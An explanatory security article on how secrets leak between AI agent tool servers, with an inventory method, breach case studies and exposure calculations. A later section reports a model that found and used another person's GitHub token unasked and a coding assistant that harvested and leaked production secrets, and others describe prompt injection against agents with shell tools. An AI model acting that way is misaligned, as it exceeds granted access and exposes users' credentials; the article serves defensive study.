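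When ten tool servers share a machine, the cloud identity attached to that machine has the same weakness as Tymshare's compiler. The permission comes from where a program runs, and the metadata service usually gives the identity's credentials to any program that can connect to it. If the identity can read customer files because the file storage tool needs them, the search server can read them too. Giving each tool its own user account would protect the configuration file but would not block access to the metadata service. Containers often allow that access too, unless the administrator blocks it.

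Suppose the company now moves its twelve secrets from the configuration file to the cloud provider's secret manager, and allows the machine's identity to fetch them. The secrets no longer appear in backups, and the provider can log each time someone reads one. But any tool server on the machine can request all twelve, and the log will record every request as coming from the machine.

The metadata service issues credentials that expire, often within hours. This limits an attacker who copies a credential and then loses access to the search server, but one who still controls the server can request new credentials.

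This route can also let an attacker take actions that don't appear on any list of secrets. If an identity can create machines, change firewall rules or delete backups, all ten tools can do the same. A laptop normally has no metadata service, but a cloud provider's command-line tools save the user's login in the home directory, so the attacker can get similar permissions by reading those files.

### The orchestrator's credential store

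An orchestrator that connects to remote tool servers has to save its logins between sessions. Claude Code, for instance, stores an OAuth token and a client registration for each remote server the user signs in to. Anyone holding one of these tokens can call the remote server it belongs to, which may be as damaging as having the separate secrets that server uses to contact outside services.

How well stored credentials are protected depends on where they are kept. If they are in a plain-text file, a tool server running under the same account can read them all. The operating system's credential storage is encrypted, so someone who steals a backup or copies the disk can't read them. Its protection against other programs run by the same user varies by system. macOS can tie an entry to a particular application, while on Windows a program can usually read entries belonging to the same user's other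 programs.

Companies often keep secrets in a vault, a service that releases them to programs that identify themselves. The orchestrator then needs a vault token. If that token is in the orchestrator's environment, the search server's reach has not changed, because the token gives access to all twelve secrets. An auditor who only counts variables will mistake the drop from twelve secrets to one for an improvement.

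Removing a tool server does not always end the exposure. When a user removes a remote server from Claude Code, the program deletes the server's stored tokens but, according to Anthropic, does not revoke them with the service that issued them. An attacker who copied a token earlier can keep using it until it expires or someone revokes it.

### What an automated audit can find

A company can trace ten tool servers by hand but will want to automate part of the work if it has two hundred. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) presents mcp-sec-audit, a program that examines a tool server before a company deploys it.

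The program's static analysis searches Python code and tool descriptions for patterns that suggest a capability, such as a command that starts another program or opens a file for writing. Its dynamic analysis runs the server in a container and sends it hostile inputs, while a monitor in the Linux kernel records the files the server opens, the programs it starts and the connections it makes. The program combines the capabilities it finds into a risk score out of 100 and recommends precautions, such as making a folder read-only.

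The researchers first tried static analysis on a malicious tool they had written. In under two seconds, the analysis found all three of the tool's risky capabilities (running commands, using files and using the network) and gave the tool a score of 42.5, or medium risk.

The paper next tests the program on MCPTox, a benchmark of attacks that hide instructions in tool descriptions, based on 45 real MCP servers. The program flagged 367 of the 491 samples, or 74.7%. The paper also reports a detection rate of 100% for samples with explicit signs of a capability, but that is nearly true by definition because the program looks for those signs. Of the 663 capabilities it identified, only 24 involved access to environment variables.

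Finally, they tested both methods on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. Static analysis detected both Python servers but none of the seven JavaScript servers, because it cannot yet analyze JavaScript. Dynamic analysis detected all nine.

That last result is weaker than it looks. Five of the JavaScript servers, with flaws as different as outdated packages and a misleading name, received the same score of 60.7. The monitor may have been detecting behaviour they share, such as JavaScript server startup, instead of their individual flaws. The experiments included no harmless servers, so they give no false-positive rate. The paper also reports that dynamic scores were 36.2 points higher on average, but the scores it lists differ by about 52.

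The scores are also a poor basis for blocking code changes. Huang and colleagues suggest that a company could automatically reject changes that the program rates as critical, but nothing in their three experiments received that rating, so the rule would have blocked nothing. The program rated 92.3% of the MCPTox samples as low risk and the rest as medium, and it rated none of the nine vulnerable servers above high.

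The program has a more basic limit for tracing reach: it reports what a server's code does, while reach depends on what any code running in the same place could do. If a search server has never opened a file, the program will report no file access. But if an attacker replaces the server's code, the new code can open every file the old code had permission to open.

The program is more useful for working out what a tool needs. If dynamic analysis exercises every function of the search server and the server never opens a personal file, the company has good reason to remove its file access. Dynamic analysis needs Linux and privileged containers, which have wide control over the host machine, so it makes sense to run it on a spare machine with dummy secrets.

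### Filling in the grid

The inventory is a grid with one row for each secret and one column for each tool. A cell contains "needs" if the tool cannot do its job without the secret, and "can reach" if the tool doesn't need the secret but could get it.

1. **List the secrets.** Start with the outside services and look up which tokens each has issued. This turns up old tokens that no longer appear in any configuration file. Record the name and permissions of each secret but not its value.
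2. **Mark the needs.** For each tool, name the operation that requires the secret. If nobody can name one, remove the secret in a test copy and see what breaks.
3. **Record how each tool runs.** Note the kit and version, the user account, the machine, the folders it can open and the network addresses it can contact.
4. **Check every route for every tool.** Look at its variables, files, shared memory, cloud identity and access to credential stores. Write down the route next to each "can reach", because the repair depends on it.
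5. **Follow the chains.** If a secret opens a vault or another account, add whatever is inside. Repeat until the grid stops changing.

Suppose the company has improved parts of its original setup. Eight secrets are still in the configuration file. The database password and the storage key are now in the cloud's secret manager, and the orchestrator fetches them at start-up using the machine's identity. The two payment secrets exist only on a separate machine that runs the payments server.

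Web search is still a local process under the orchestrator's account, with a short allowlist of variables. The bug tracker is a plug-in inside the orchestrator. Chat runs in a container with its own files and only its own token, but it can contact the metadata service. The grid for these four tools looks like this:

| Secret | Web search | Bug tracker | Chat | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search API key | Needs | Can reach (memory) | – | – |
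| Tracker token | Can reach (file) | Needs | – | – |
| Chat token | Can reach (file) | Can reach (memory) | Needs | – |
| Mailbox token | Can reach (file) | Can reach (memory) | – | – |
| Calendar token | Can reach (file) | Can reach (memory) | – | – |
| Document-store token | Can reach (file) | Can reach (memory) | – | – |
| Repository token | Can reach (file) | Can reach (memory) | – | – |
| Package-registry token | Can reach (file) | Can reach (memory) | – | – |
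| Database password | Can reach (cloud identity) | Can reach (memory) | Can reach (cloud identity) | – |
| Storage key | Can reach (cloud identity) | Can reach (memory) | Can reach (cloud identity) | – |
| Payment API key | – | – | – | Needs |
| Refund-signing key | – | – | – | Needs |
| **Total within reach** | **10** | **10** | **3** | **2** |

The four tools need five secrets between them but can reach 25, counting a secret once for each tool that can reach it. In the original arrangement, the count would have been 48. Most of the remaining excess comes from web search and the bug tracker, which need different fixes. Moving the configuration file out of the search server's reach would lower the count by seven, but it wouldn't restrict the bug tracker plug-in, which has the secrets in memory.

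The grid shows only one route per cell, though some cells have several. The bug tracker could also read the configuration file and contact the metadata service. If the company moves the bug tracker into a separate process but leaves it under the same account, its total will still be ten.

The chat tool can reach the customer database through a network address that appears nowhere in its container's configuration. A reviewer who checked the tool's variables and files would find a single token and might conclude that the tool is isolated.

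The payments column needs the most careful reading. The search server cannot read the payment key, but the orchestrator may keep the access token it needs to call the payments server in a file the search server can open. An attacker could then use the token to request a payment without the key. The company should therefore add rows for important actions, such as "send a payment" or "delete a repository", and trace them in the same way.

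Email could also undo the separation, because many services send password-reset links by email. If the agent's mailbox receives those links for the company's account with its payment provider, an attacker with the mailbox token could reset the password, sign in and create a new payment key without access to the separate machine. The search server's total would rise again when the company traced this chain.

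## What breaches show

The mailbox chain is hypothetical, but attackers followed a similar route in the August 2025 breach at the software company Salesloft. They copied companies' sales records and searched them for passwords to other systems. Several recent breaches, including this one, allow a rough judgement of what would have happened if each tool had had its own identity. Separate identities would probably have stopped some of these attacks early and made no difference to others.

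### Salesloft Drift: a chatbot's store of customer tokens

Drift is Salesloft's AI chat agent, which companies use to talk to potential customers. It connects to services such as Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. To connect, Drift held OAuth tokens for its client companies' accounts.

The attacker got into a GitHub account before reaching the tokens. According to The Record, Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, found that someone had access to the Salesloft account from March to June 2025. The intruder downloaded material from several code repositories, added a guest user and set up workflows. Salesloft's statement, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, says the attacker then entered Drift's environment on Amazon's cloud and took the tokens there. CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the attacker got into the GitHub account.

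*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is Google's account of what followed. From about 8 to 18 August, the attacker used the tokens to query customers' Salesforce data. The attacker first counted each company's accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases, then exported the records, requesting up to 10,000 support cases in one query. The attacker then searched the stolen data for Amazon access keys, passwords and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Larsen and colleagues think the campaign's main purpose was to harvest credentials.

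Support cases are a good place to look for credentials because people often paste passwords or keys into them when asking for help. A company that traced Drift's reach only by listing its tokens would have found the Salesforce token but might have missed the secrets that its own staff and customers had typed into Salesforce.

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August. Salesloft initially said that customers who didn't connect Drift to Salesforce were safe, but on 28 August Google told all Drift customers to treat every token connected to the platform as potentially compromised. Google had found that the attacker had also used tokens for Drift's email integration to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

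Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of over 700 "potentially impacted" organisations. Some of those may have lost nothing.

It is unclear whether separate tool identities would have limited the Drift breach. If Drift had run its Salesforce and email connectors as separate tools, each with its own identity and token store, an attacker who took over only the email connector could not have reached Salesforce. But this attacker was inside Drift's cloud environment, and someone with administrator control of a cloud account can usually act as any identity in it. Salesloft has not said how much control the attacker had.

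Even with perfect separation between connectors, the Salesforce connector would have held every customer's Salesforce token. Separating the tokens by customer would have done more to reduce the number of victims. Narrow permissions helped with email, because the attacker could open only the mailboxes that someone had specifically connected to Drift.

### Mittwald: an MCP server that handled customers' sessions

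Mittwald is a German web host whose customers are mainly agencies that build websites for other businesses. It ran an MCP server that let customers' AI assistants work in mStudio, its control panel. Managing director Robert Meyer published an incident report on 7 November 2026. *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026) summarises the report in English.

According to Meyer's timeline, the attacker first tested a flaw in the MCP server on 21 October. Two days later they began registering test accounts, behaving like a normal customer and trying simple injection attacks. On 27 October they opened another account and exploited the flaw five minutes later. Mittwald noticed odd behaviour on 4 November, eight days after the exploit, and switched the server off.

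The attacker had read the session tokens of customers who used the MCP server. A session token shows that its holder has logged in, so a thief can use it without the password or the second factor. Each token carried all of the customer's rights in mStudio, across every project the customer could open. For an agency, that could mean dozens of clients' websites. Mittwald counted 56 compromised projects, but we can't tell from that count how many tokens the attacker read or how many customers owned the projects.

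Mittwald revoked all the tokens, but that didn't undo everything an attacker could have done with them. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Mittwald*, the company advised affected customers to look for SSH users they didn't create, because an attacker who adds a login during a stolen session can keep using it after the session ends. It also advised them to replace any credentials stored in their projects, such as those for databases, mail accounts and outside services.

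The cause is still unclear. *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host* (Martin, 2026) reported that the flaw could have been in Mittwald's own code or in open-source MCP libraries. By 13 November, according to Cornelißen, Mittwald had not published the detailed account it promised, and the MCP server was still offline. A second attack had exploited a flaw in the company's website, though Mittwald said it found no access to internal systems.

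Meyer believes the attacker used AI tools, because the logs show only seconds between some steps. Ordinary scripts are that fast too, and Mittwald gave no other evidence.

The damage depended on how much each token could do. Separate tool identities would probably have changed little, since the attack involved one tool whose job required access to customers' accounts. Cornelißen recommends limiting such tokens to a single project or to read-only access. If an agency had connected its assistant with a token for one client's project, stealing that token would have exposed only that project. Tokens would also have been less useful to a thief if the MCP server had accepted them but mStudio's login had not.

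*From Path Traversal to Supply Chain Compromise* describes a configuration bug that let outsiders read files on a popular service that hosts MCP tool servers for other people. One of the files held an administrative credential with more power than it needed. An attacker could have used it to reach over 3,000 hosted servers and potentially their customers' API keys. Ferry, who works at the security company GitGuardian, found the bug through research, and the host quickly fixed it. A credential that managed only one server would have exposed only that server's secrets.

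### LiteLLM's poisoned package

LiteLLM is an open-source Python library that lets a program call over 100 language-model services in the same way. In March 2026, attackers published two versions of it that stole secrets from the computers that installed them. An earlier theft by a different tool made this possible.

LiteLLM's build pipeline, the automated system that tests its code and publishes its releases, always installed and ran the latest version of a security scanner called Trivy. According to JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*, attackers had poisoned Trivy, and it copied credentials from the pipeline, which someone later used to publish the bad releases. LiteLLM's team is a little more cautious, saying it believes the compromise came from Trivy.

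A scanner needs permission to read code and report known flaws, but not to publish anything. If the publishing credential had existed only in a separate release job, the poisoned scanner could not have taken it. Separate identities would have been more likely to stop the attack from spreading here than in any of the other cases. In OWASP's terms, the scanner belongs under supply chain vulnerabilities and the unnecessary publishing credential under ASI03. LiteLLM has since rebuilt its pipeline with isolated environments and a stronger separation of releases.

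LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) describes the second theft. The poisoned versions appeared on PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages, at 10:39 UTC on 24 March. PyPI quarantined them after about 40 minutes. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, add that LiteLLM and PyPI had deleted them by 16:00. The malware searched for environment variables, SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and tokens for Kubernetes, a system for running containers. It encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's.

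InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) reports over 40,000 downloads of a compromised version. That figure is plausible for such a short time, because LiteLLM normally gets about 3 million downloads a day, or roughly 83,000 every 40 minutes. But it is a poor estimate of the number of victims, because an automated build system may download the same package hundreds of times a day, and a single download can end up in a container image that runs on many machines.

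One victim received the malware through a local tool server. Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, was running an MCP plug-in inside the coding application Cursor. The plug-in depended indirectly on LiteLLM without specifying a version. FutureSearch's *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor* explains that uvx, a program that downloads Python packages as needed, fetched the poisoned release automatically. It says the attack involved no prompt injection or LLM trickery.

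The malicious code could run without the agent calling a tool. As FutureSearch (2026) reported on the day, version 1.82.8 contained a file that ran every time Python started with the package installed. That file launched another Python process, which would have run the file again. This probably explains why McMahon's computer became so slow that he investigated.

A tool identity alone would not have protected a laptop like this, because the plug-in ran under the user's own account. Keeping SSH keys and saved cloud logins out of its reach would have required a separate account or a container. A simpler measure, specifying exact dependency versions, protected LiteLLM's official container image from this attack, but it only helps until someone updates to a bad version.

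### Gateways and workflow platforms

Companies can also run LiteLLM as a gateway between their applications and the providers that host models. The gateway holds the keys for every provider, so applications don't need their own. Microsoft (2026) investigated an intrusion into one such gateway and attacks on two other AI platforms, but does not report how many organisations were affected by any of them.

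LiteLLM's gateway let administrators test an MCP server before saving its settings. An administrator supplied the command that starts the server, and the gateway ran it as a child process. A flaw in this feature let a user run any command. A second flaw, in a web library that LiteLLM uses, could let an attacker run commands without logging in. Microsoft thinks this is probably how the attacker got in.

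1. **Environment.** The attacker's code read the variables with which the gateway had started and picked out the providers' API keys, the gateway's master key, the database connection details and anything else that looked like a secret.
2. **Database.** With the connection details, it logged in to the gateway's database and copied the tables of model settings and virtual keys. Virtual keys are ones that the gateway issues to its own users.
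3. **Continued access.** The attacker added an SSH key to a service account and prepared the machine to mine cryptocurrency.

An allowlist of environment variables, like the one in MCP's Python SDK, would not have stopped the first step, because the attacker's code read the gateway's variables directly instead of inheriting them. Running each tool server in a container under a separate account, with no access to the gateway's process or database, would have left that code with almost nothing to steal. That isolation would not protect against a flaw in how the gateway itself handles requests, because the gateway needs the providers' keys to work.

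The attacker probably bypassed the login for Kestra, which runs automated workflows, then created a workflow that ran shell commands. Kestra was in a container but had access to the Docker socket, which programs use to control the other containers on the same machine. The attacker used the socket to retrieve those containers' settings and read each one's environment variables.

Giving every container its own token would have made no difference, because Kestra could retrieve them all through the Docker socket. In a grid like the one for the ten-tool company, Kestra's column would have "can reach (Docker socket)" for every secret stored in another container's environment. The fix is to remove Kestra's access to the socket or store the other secrets where Docker can't read them.

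The third platform, RAGFlow, processes documents for use by language models. The attacker altered its start-up code to send out a copy of every provider key that an administrator entered. Separate identities would not have prevented this, because RAGFlow had to handle those keys. If a company replaces its keys before it removes the malicious code, the code will send the new keys to the attacker too.

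### Attacks on decoy systems

The cloud security company Wiz set up honeypots, decoy systems that exist only to attract and record attacks, and watched them for 90 days. Most breach reports instead start with an organisation that noticed something wrong. The decoys included LiteLLM and several programs for building agents. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes what the attackers did but gives no count of attacks, and there were no victims because the targets were decoys.

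Attackers used the same LiteLLM test feature that Microsoft describes. They submitted a fake MCP server whose start command was a script that downloaded a cryptocurrency miner. The script sent back a valid MCP greeting, so the gateway reported that the test had succeeded. The script also returned other output in the description of a fake tool, where few administrators would look. Wiz warns that any product that tests an MCP configuration by running its command has the same weakness if an attacker can reach the test feature.

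Another flaw, which Wiz's researchers had found earlier in the year, let attackers bypass authentication in LiteLLM's MCP gateway. When the gateway received an invalid token, it created a blank user with no restrictions instead of refusing the request. Because any text worked as a token, including the letter "x" that attackers sent, tool identities could not limit access.

Both flaws were in LiteLLM, a popular gateway, although Wiz presents the attacks as targeting MCP servers. The flaws are better evidence about LiteLLM than about MCP servers in general.

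Some intruders took the gateway's master key from memory. They loaded LiteLLM's Python code and read the variable that holds the key, which suggests that they, or whoever wrote their tools, had studied the program closely. Microsoft recommends keeping providers' keys in a managed secret store instead of in environment variables, but the benefit is limited because the gateway still has to load a key into memory to use it.

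Wiz also recorded prompt injection against agents that had a tool for running shell commands. The attackers couldn't see the agents' replies, so they tried to make each agent contact a web address they controlled, which would confirm that it had run the command. Wiz captured the resulting activity but not the prompts, so its example prompt is a reconstruction. Some of these attacks installed a cryptocurrency miner on the machine. Giving each agent its own identity would not have stopped it from running the commands, but isolating the shell tool and restricting its permissions would have limited what the attackers could do.

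### A mail tool that copied every message

The malicious tool in the postmark-mcp case needed only its own credentials. According to Techzine's *Malware in MCP server reveals fundamental security problem*, postmark-mcp was an MCP server for sending email, with about 1,500 downloads a week. In version 1.0.16, its developer added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every message to an outside address. The copies included password resets, invoices and internal memos. The security company Koi noticed the change in the server's behaviour. Nobody has published a reliable number of victims, and, as with LiteLLM, weekly downloads are a poor guide to it.

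The server had a good reason to send email, and it sent every message through access its users had meant to give it. Giving it a separate identity that could only send email would still have allowed the whole attack. That restriction would have kept the server away from the users' other secrets, but the attacker could still have used the stolen password resets to get into some of the accounts those secrets protected. A rule limiting recipients might have stopped the copies if it ran outside the server and also checked blind-copy addresses.

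### Agents that leaked or borrowed secrets

Some leaks happen without an attacker. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak* that an AI coding assistant leaked production passwords and tokens for a human resources system. During a routine code review, the assistant could not find its configuration file and collected the variables on the whole computer. It repeatedly read entire configuration files across ten sessions.

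The assistant's explanation of its behaviour is weak evidence of why this happened, because a language model can write a convincing explanation whether or not it is true. A log of the files the assistant opened would be more useful.

A person who has leaked a password once will probably be more careful next time, but an agent often starts a new session with no memory of the last one. A restriction on the account that the file-reading tool runs under would apply in all ten sessions. Giving each service its own token would not help if the coding tool could read one file containing all the tokens. A tool that returned only the requested setting, instead of the whole file, would have exposed much less.

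The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's February 2026 report on the model's testing, describes a case where the model used an access token that nobody had given it. The model needed to log in to GitHub for a task. Instead of asking the user to log in, it searched for a token, found one it recognized as someone else's, and used it.

GitHub accepted the token because such a token works for anyone who presents it. Its log would have attributed the agent's actions to the token's owner. If the agent had had its own GitHub identity, it would have had less reason to look for a token, but the one it found would still have worked. Keeping other people's tokens out of any place the agent can search is a more dependable fix.

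### The cases sorted by cause

| Cause | Case | What the attacker or agent could reach | Reported scale | Would separate tool identities have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tool could read secrets around it | Trivy in LiteLLM's pipeline | Publishing credentials | One pipeline | Very likely |
| | LiteLLM package on a laptop | Variables, SSH keys, cloud logins | Over 40,000 downloads | Only with a separate account or container |
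| | LiteLLM gateway | Provider keys, master key, database | Not disclosed | Yes, if tool servers had also run in isolation |
| | Kestra | Other containers' variables | Not disclosed | Not while Kestra could use the Docker socket |
| One service pooled customers' access | Salesloft Drift | Customers' tokens, then secrets in their data | Over 700 organisations potentially affected | Partly |
| | Mittwald | Session tokens with customers' full rights | 56 projects | Little; narrower tokens would have |
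| | MCP hosting service | Administrative credential | Over 3,000 servers exposed in research | Yes, with one narrow credential per server |
| A component abused access it needed | postmark-mcp | Every email it sent | About 1,500 downloads a week | No |
| | RAGFlow | Newly entered provider keys | Not disclosed | No |
| An agent found secrets by itself | Configuration leak | Production passwords, HR tokens | Ten sessions | Only if the file tool could not open the files |
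| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Another person's GitHub token | One described case | Not by themselves |

The decoy study is not in the table because it recorded several kinds of attack and had no victims.

The scale column can't be used to compare causes, because it mixes counts of organisations, projects, servers and downloads, and two of the larger numbers describe possible harm. Salesloft Drift and Mittwald, the two breaches with a published count of affected organisations or projects, also involved services that held tokens for many customers. They are good evidence that pooling tokens is dangerous, but weak evidence about what happens when a tool server inherits its orchestrator's environment.

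Cases like those two are also more likely to become public. A service that loses its customers' tokens has to warn the customers, and somebody usually publishes the warning, but a company that loses its own chat token through a developer's laptop may never tell anyone. Many of the technical accounts come from security companies, which tend to write about attacks their products can detect.

An attack also has to attract attention before anyone can report it. The LiteLLM malware slowed a computer badly enough for its owner to investigate, and cryptocurrency miners keep processors busy. Malicious code that reads its own environment variables once, sends out one token and stops may leave very little to notice. We therefore can't tell from the published cases whether quiet thefts of inherited secrets are rare or much more common than those cases suggest.

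There is also no count of the agent systems that share secrets between tools and have had no breach, so nobody can calculate how likely a shared environment is to lead to a theft in a given year. The answers in the last column assume that the attacker would have done the same thing against a better-defended system, but the people who poisoned Trivy might have found another way to publish a malicious version of LiteLLM.

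## Estimating the exposure with shared and separate identities

Even without a known rate of theft, a company can estimate how much separate identities would help under assumptions it chooses. Suppose the ten-tool company keeps its original arrangement, where every tool can read all twelve secrets, and each tool has a 2% chance per year of being compromised. The probabilities and dollar amounts in this example are illustrative, and a company should replace them with its own estimates.

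### The basic calculation

A secret's exposure is the probability that an attacker gets it during the year. If all ten tools can read the secret, it stays safe only when all ten tools stay safe. Each tool does so with probability 0.98, so if the compromises are independent, the exposure is:

1 − 0.98^10 = 1 − 0.817 = 18.3%

The expected number of lost secrets is 12 × 0.183, or about 2.2 a year. With perfect separation, only the tool that needs a secret can read it, so the exposure falls to 2% and the expected loss to 12 × 0.02 = 0.24 secrets a year, about a ninth as much.

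With shared secrets, the company loses either all twelve in a year or none. Separate secrets don't change the 18.3% chance that an attacker takes over at least one tool that year, but they reduce the average loss in a year when that happens to about 1.3 secrets (0.24 / 0.183).

The general formula works for any arrangement between these extremes. If tool i has a yearly chance of compromise p_i, and R(s) is the set of tools that can reach secret s, then:

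exposure(s) = 1 − the product of (1 − p_i) over every tool i in R(s)

The expected number of lost secrets is the sum of all the exposures. R(s) comes straight from the inventory grid, because it is every tool with an entry in that secret's row. In the partly improved grid for four tools, two tools can reach seven of the secrets, three tools can reach another three, and one tool can reach the last two. The expected loss is therefore:

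7 × (1 − 0.98^2) + 3 × (1 − 0.98^3) + 2 × 0.02 = 0.49

The same four tools would have given 0.93 in the original arrangement, and would give 0.10 if each could read only what it needed.

A quicker estimate is the number of filled cells multiplied by 2%. The grid has 25 filled cells, which gives 0.50. This method can only overestimate the exposure, because it counts a secret twice if two tools that can reach it are compromised in the same year. *Optimizing Credential Blast Radius Through Trust Boundaries and Delegation* (Taipale and Lainio, 2026) applies both methods to services in general, using the simple sum to search through possible designs and then the exact formula where it has a model of how compromises depend on each other. Its probabilities are also scenario inputs.

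### Imperfect isolation

Suppose a compromised tool breaks out of its isolation a quarter of the time and then reaches every other secret. A given secret now faces a 2% risk from its own tool and a risk of 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.5% from each of the other nine:

1 − 0.98 × 0.995^9 = 6.3%

That is still about a third of the shared figure, but more than two thirds of the remaining risk now comes from tools that don't need the secret. If breakouts happened a tenth of the time, the exposure would be 3.7%. Breakouts don't change the exposure of shared secrets, since a compromised tool can already read them all.

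### One fault in all ten tools

The tools may also fail together. If all ten use the same library, one poisoned release can compromise them all, as the bad LiteLLM versions could have done. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes a flaw in mcp-remote, a single package for connecting to remote tool servers, that affected hundreds of thousands of developer environments. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (2026) warns that component diagrams exaggerate independence when several components share administration or updates.

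With a 1% yearly chance of such a failure, on top of the independent 2%, the exposures are:

- Shared: 1 − 0.99 × 0.98^10 = 19.1%
- Separate: 1 − 0.99 × 0.98 = 3.0%

The average barely changes, but the worst case becomes much more likely. With fully separate and independent tools, losing all twelve secrets in one year would require ten compromises, which is practically impossible. Now there is a 1% chance of it, and dividing the tools further would not reduce that chance. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) makes the same point about agents built on one model. A fault in the model is a common shock, and adding more agents does not reduce it.

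### A deceived agent

A deceived agent can call all ten tools without anyone stealing a secret, so what matters here is the probability that someone misuses a secret's authority, whether by stealing the secret or by steering the agent. If an attacker deceives the agent with probability 5% in a year:

- Shared: 1 − 0.95 × 0.98^10 = 22.4%
- Separate: 1 − 0.95 × 0.98 = 6.9%

Most of the 6.9% comes from the agent, and further separation won't remove it. That takes checks on each call.

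The 5% may be too low for an agent that reads strangers' text every day. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a competition with 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even at 0.5%, eleven independent attempts would have a more than 5% chance of at least one success. But most agents face less skilled and determined attackers than the contestants, and newer models have replaced both of these models.

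| Assumptions | Shared | Separate | Expected secrets affected (shared / separate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent compromises only | 18.3% | 2.0% | 2.2 / 0.24 |
| Plus breakouts a quarter of the time | 18.3% | 6.3% | 2.2 / 0.76 |
| Plus a 1% shared fault | 19.1% | 3.0% | 2.3 / 0.36 |
| Plus a 5% chance of a deceived agent | 22.4% | 6.9% | 2.7 / 0.83 |
| All three additions together | 23.2% | 11.9% | 2.8 / 1.4 |

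In the last row, the figure for separate identities is 1 − 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.995^9. Separate identities roughly halve the risk in this case, compared with a ninefold reduction in the first row. The smaller reduction is probably closer to what a real company would get. With these inputs, better isolation and checks on the agent's calls would reduce the risk more than splitting identities further.

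### Weighting secrets by damage

So far a search key has counted as much as a payment key. We can correct this by giving each secret a weight for the damage an attacker could do with it, multiplying each weight by the secret's exposure, and adding up the results.

Suppose the company's repository token turns out to be an administrator key that could do 100 units of damage, while each of the other eleven secrets could do 1. The company has time for only one of two repairs:

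| Repair | Expected secrets lost | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|
| Separate the eleven ordinary secrets and leave the administrator key shared | 11 × 0.02 + 0.183 = 0.40 | 11 × 0.02 + 100 × 0.183 = 18.5 |
| Separate only the administrator key | 11 × 0.183 + 0.02 = 2.0 | 11 × 0.183 + 100 × 0.02 = 4.0 |

The first repair is five times better when measured by the number of secrets, but the second is more than four times better when measured by damage, and it involves one secret instead of eleven. The company doesn't need to know whether the right weight is 50 or 100, because the second repair is better whenever the administrator key could do more damage than the other eleven secrets combined.

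If the code tool's administrator key can be used to issue new copies of the other eleven secrets, anyone who takes over that tool gets those too. Even with otherwise perfect separation, the exposure of each secret held by another tool would rise from 2% to 1 − 0.98^2, or about 4%.

The gap between harmless and dangerous actions varies widely across published weights. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses weights of 1, 3, 9 and 27, depending on whether an action is reversible and whether it affects other people or money. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) scores resources from 0 to 1, with 40% of the score for how many people or systems an action affects, 40% for irreversibility and 20% for sensitivity. Its illustrative scores include 0.14 for a calendar entry and 0.88 for a production database. These scores may be fine for ranking resources, but adding them up is risky because seven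 calendar entries would outweigh the database. Official scales can also be coarse. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) reports that Microsoft's scale assigns the same level to a permission that reaches 355 endpoints and one that reaches 11.

Nagaraj and Lee treat harm as a list of separate quantities and object to combining them into a single total. They argue that no rate for converting exposed customer records into dollars is defensible, and that fixing one "hides a value judgement inside a constant".

 

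The warning is fair, particularly for irreversible harm such as the publication of a customer database. A company can still use a total to decide which repairs to make first, provided it lists irreversible harms separately and checks whether other plausible weights would change the order.

Nagaraj and Lee estimate expected harm as the probability of a harmful action times its severity times its blast radius, meaning everything the action can affect. They also show that multiplying the averages of these three factors can understate the harm, because one skilled attacker can raise all three at once by triggering the action, suppressing the logs and gaining extra permissions. In their worked example, which also uses illustrative inputs, the true expected loss is 2.1 times the product of the averages.

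### How others measure reach

Published work usually calls reach "blast radius", but definitions differ in what they count. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) counts the resources and effects that one mistake or compromise can reach before a new authorisation decision. This is close to the inventory grid because it includes indirect routes, such as services that will act for the agent. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorisation in agents, describes a similar approach that counts every resource a subject can access in a permission graph.

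*Who Can Make the Action Happen?* points out that a simple graph can't express an action that needs two things at once. Suppose a refund requires both the payment API key and the refund-signing key. If the company moved the signing key to a separate tool, an attacker would have to take over both tools, which has a probability of 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04%. With all secrets shared, the probability is 18.3%.

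Muruaga uses a narrower definition, which covers only resources that are within an agent's permissions and fit its remaining risk budget. Under it, a sub-agent can never reach more than the agent that delegated to it. But the definition applies to requests that pass through the enforcement system, so it would leave out a configuration file that a hostile tool opens directly.

Other measures answer different questions:

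- **Victims.** *CARI* (2026) divides the number of compromised agents by ten, the number that used one malicious service. The average was 84.7% with GPT-5.4-mini and 98.0% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but this doesn't show how much each victim lost.
- **Unneeded calls.** Sharma and colleagues offer a defence many tool calls that a task doesn't need and measure the harm-weighted share it allows. This tests the checks on an agent, not the secrets around a tool.
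- **A combined score.** agent-bom's *Blast Radius*, part of an open-source scanner, rates each software flaw from 0 to 10. The score mixes the flaw's severity and chance of exploitation with the number of agents, credentials and tools it affects, so a likely attack on a minor tool could score the same as an unlikely one on a major tool.

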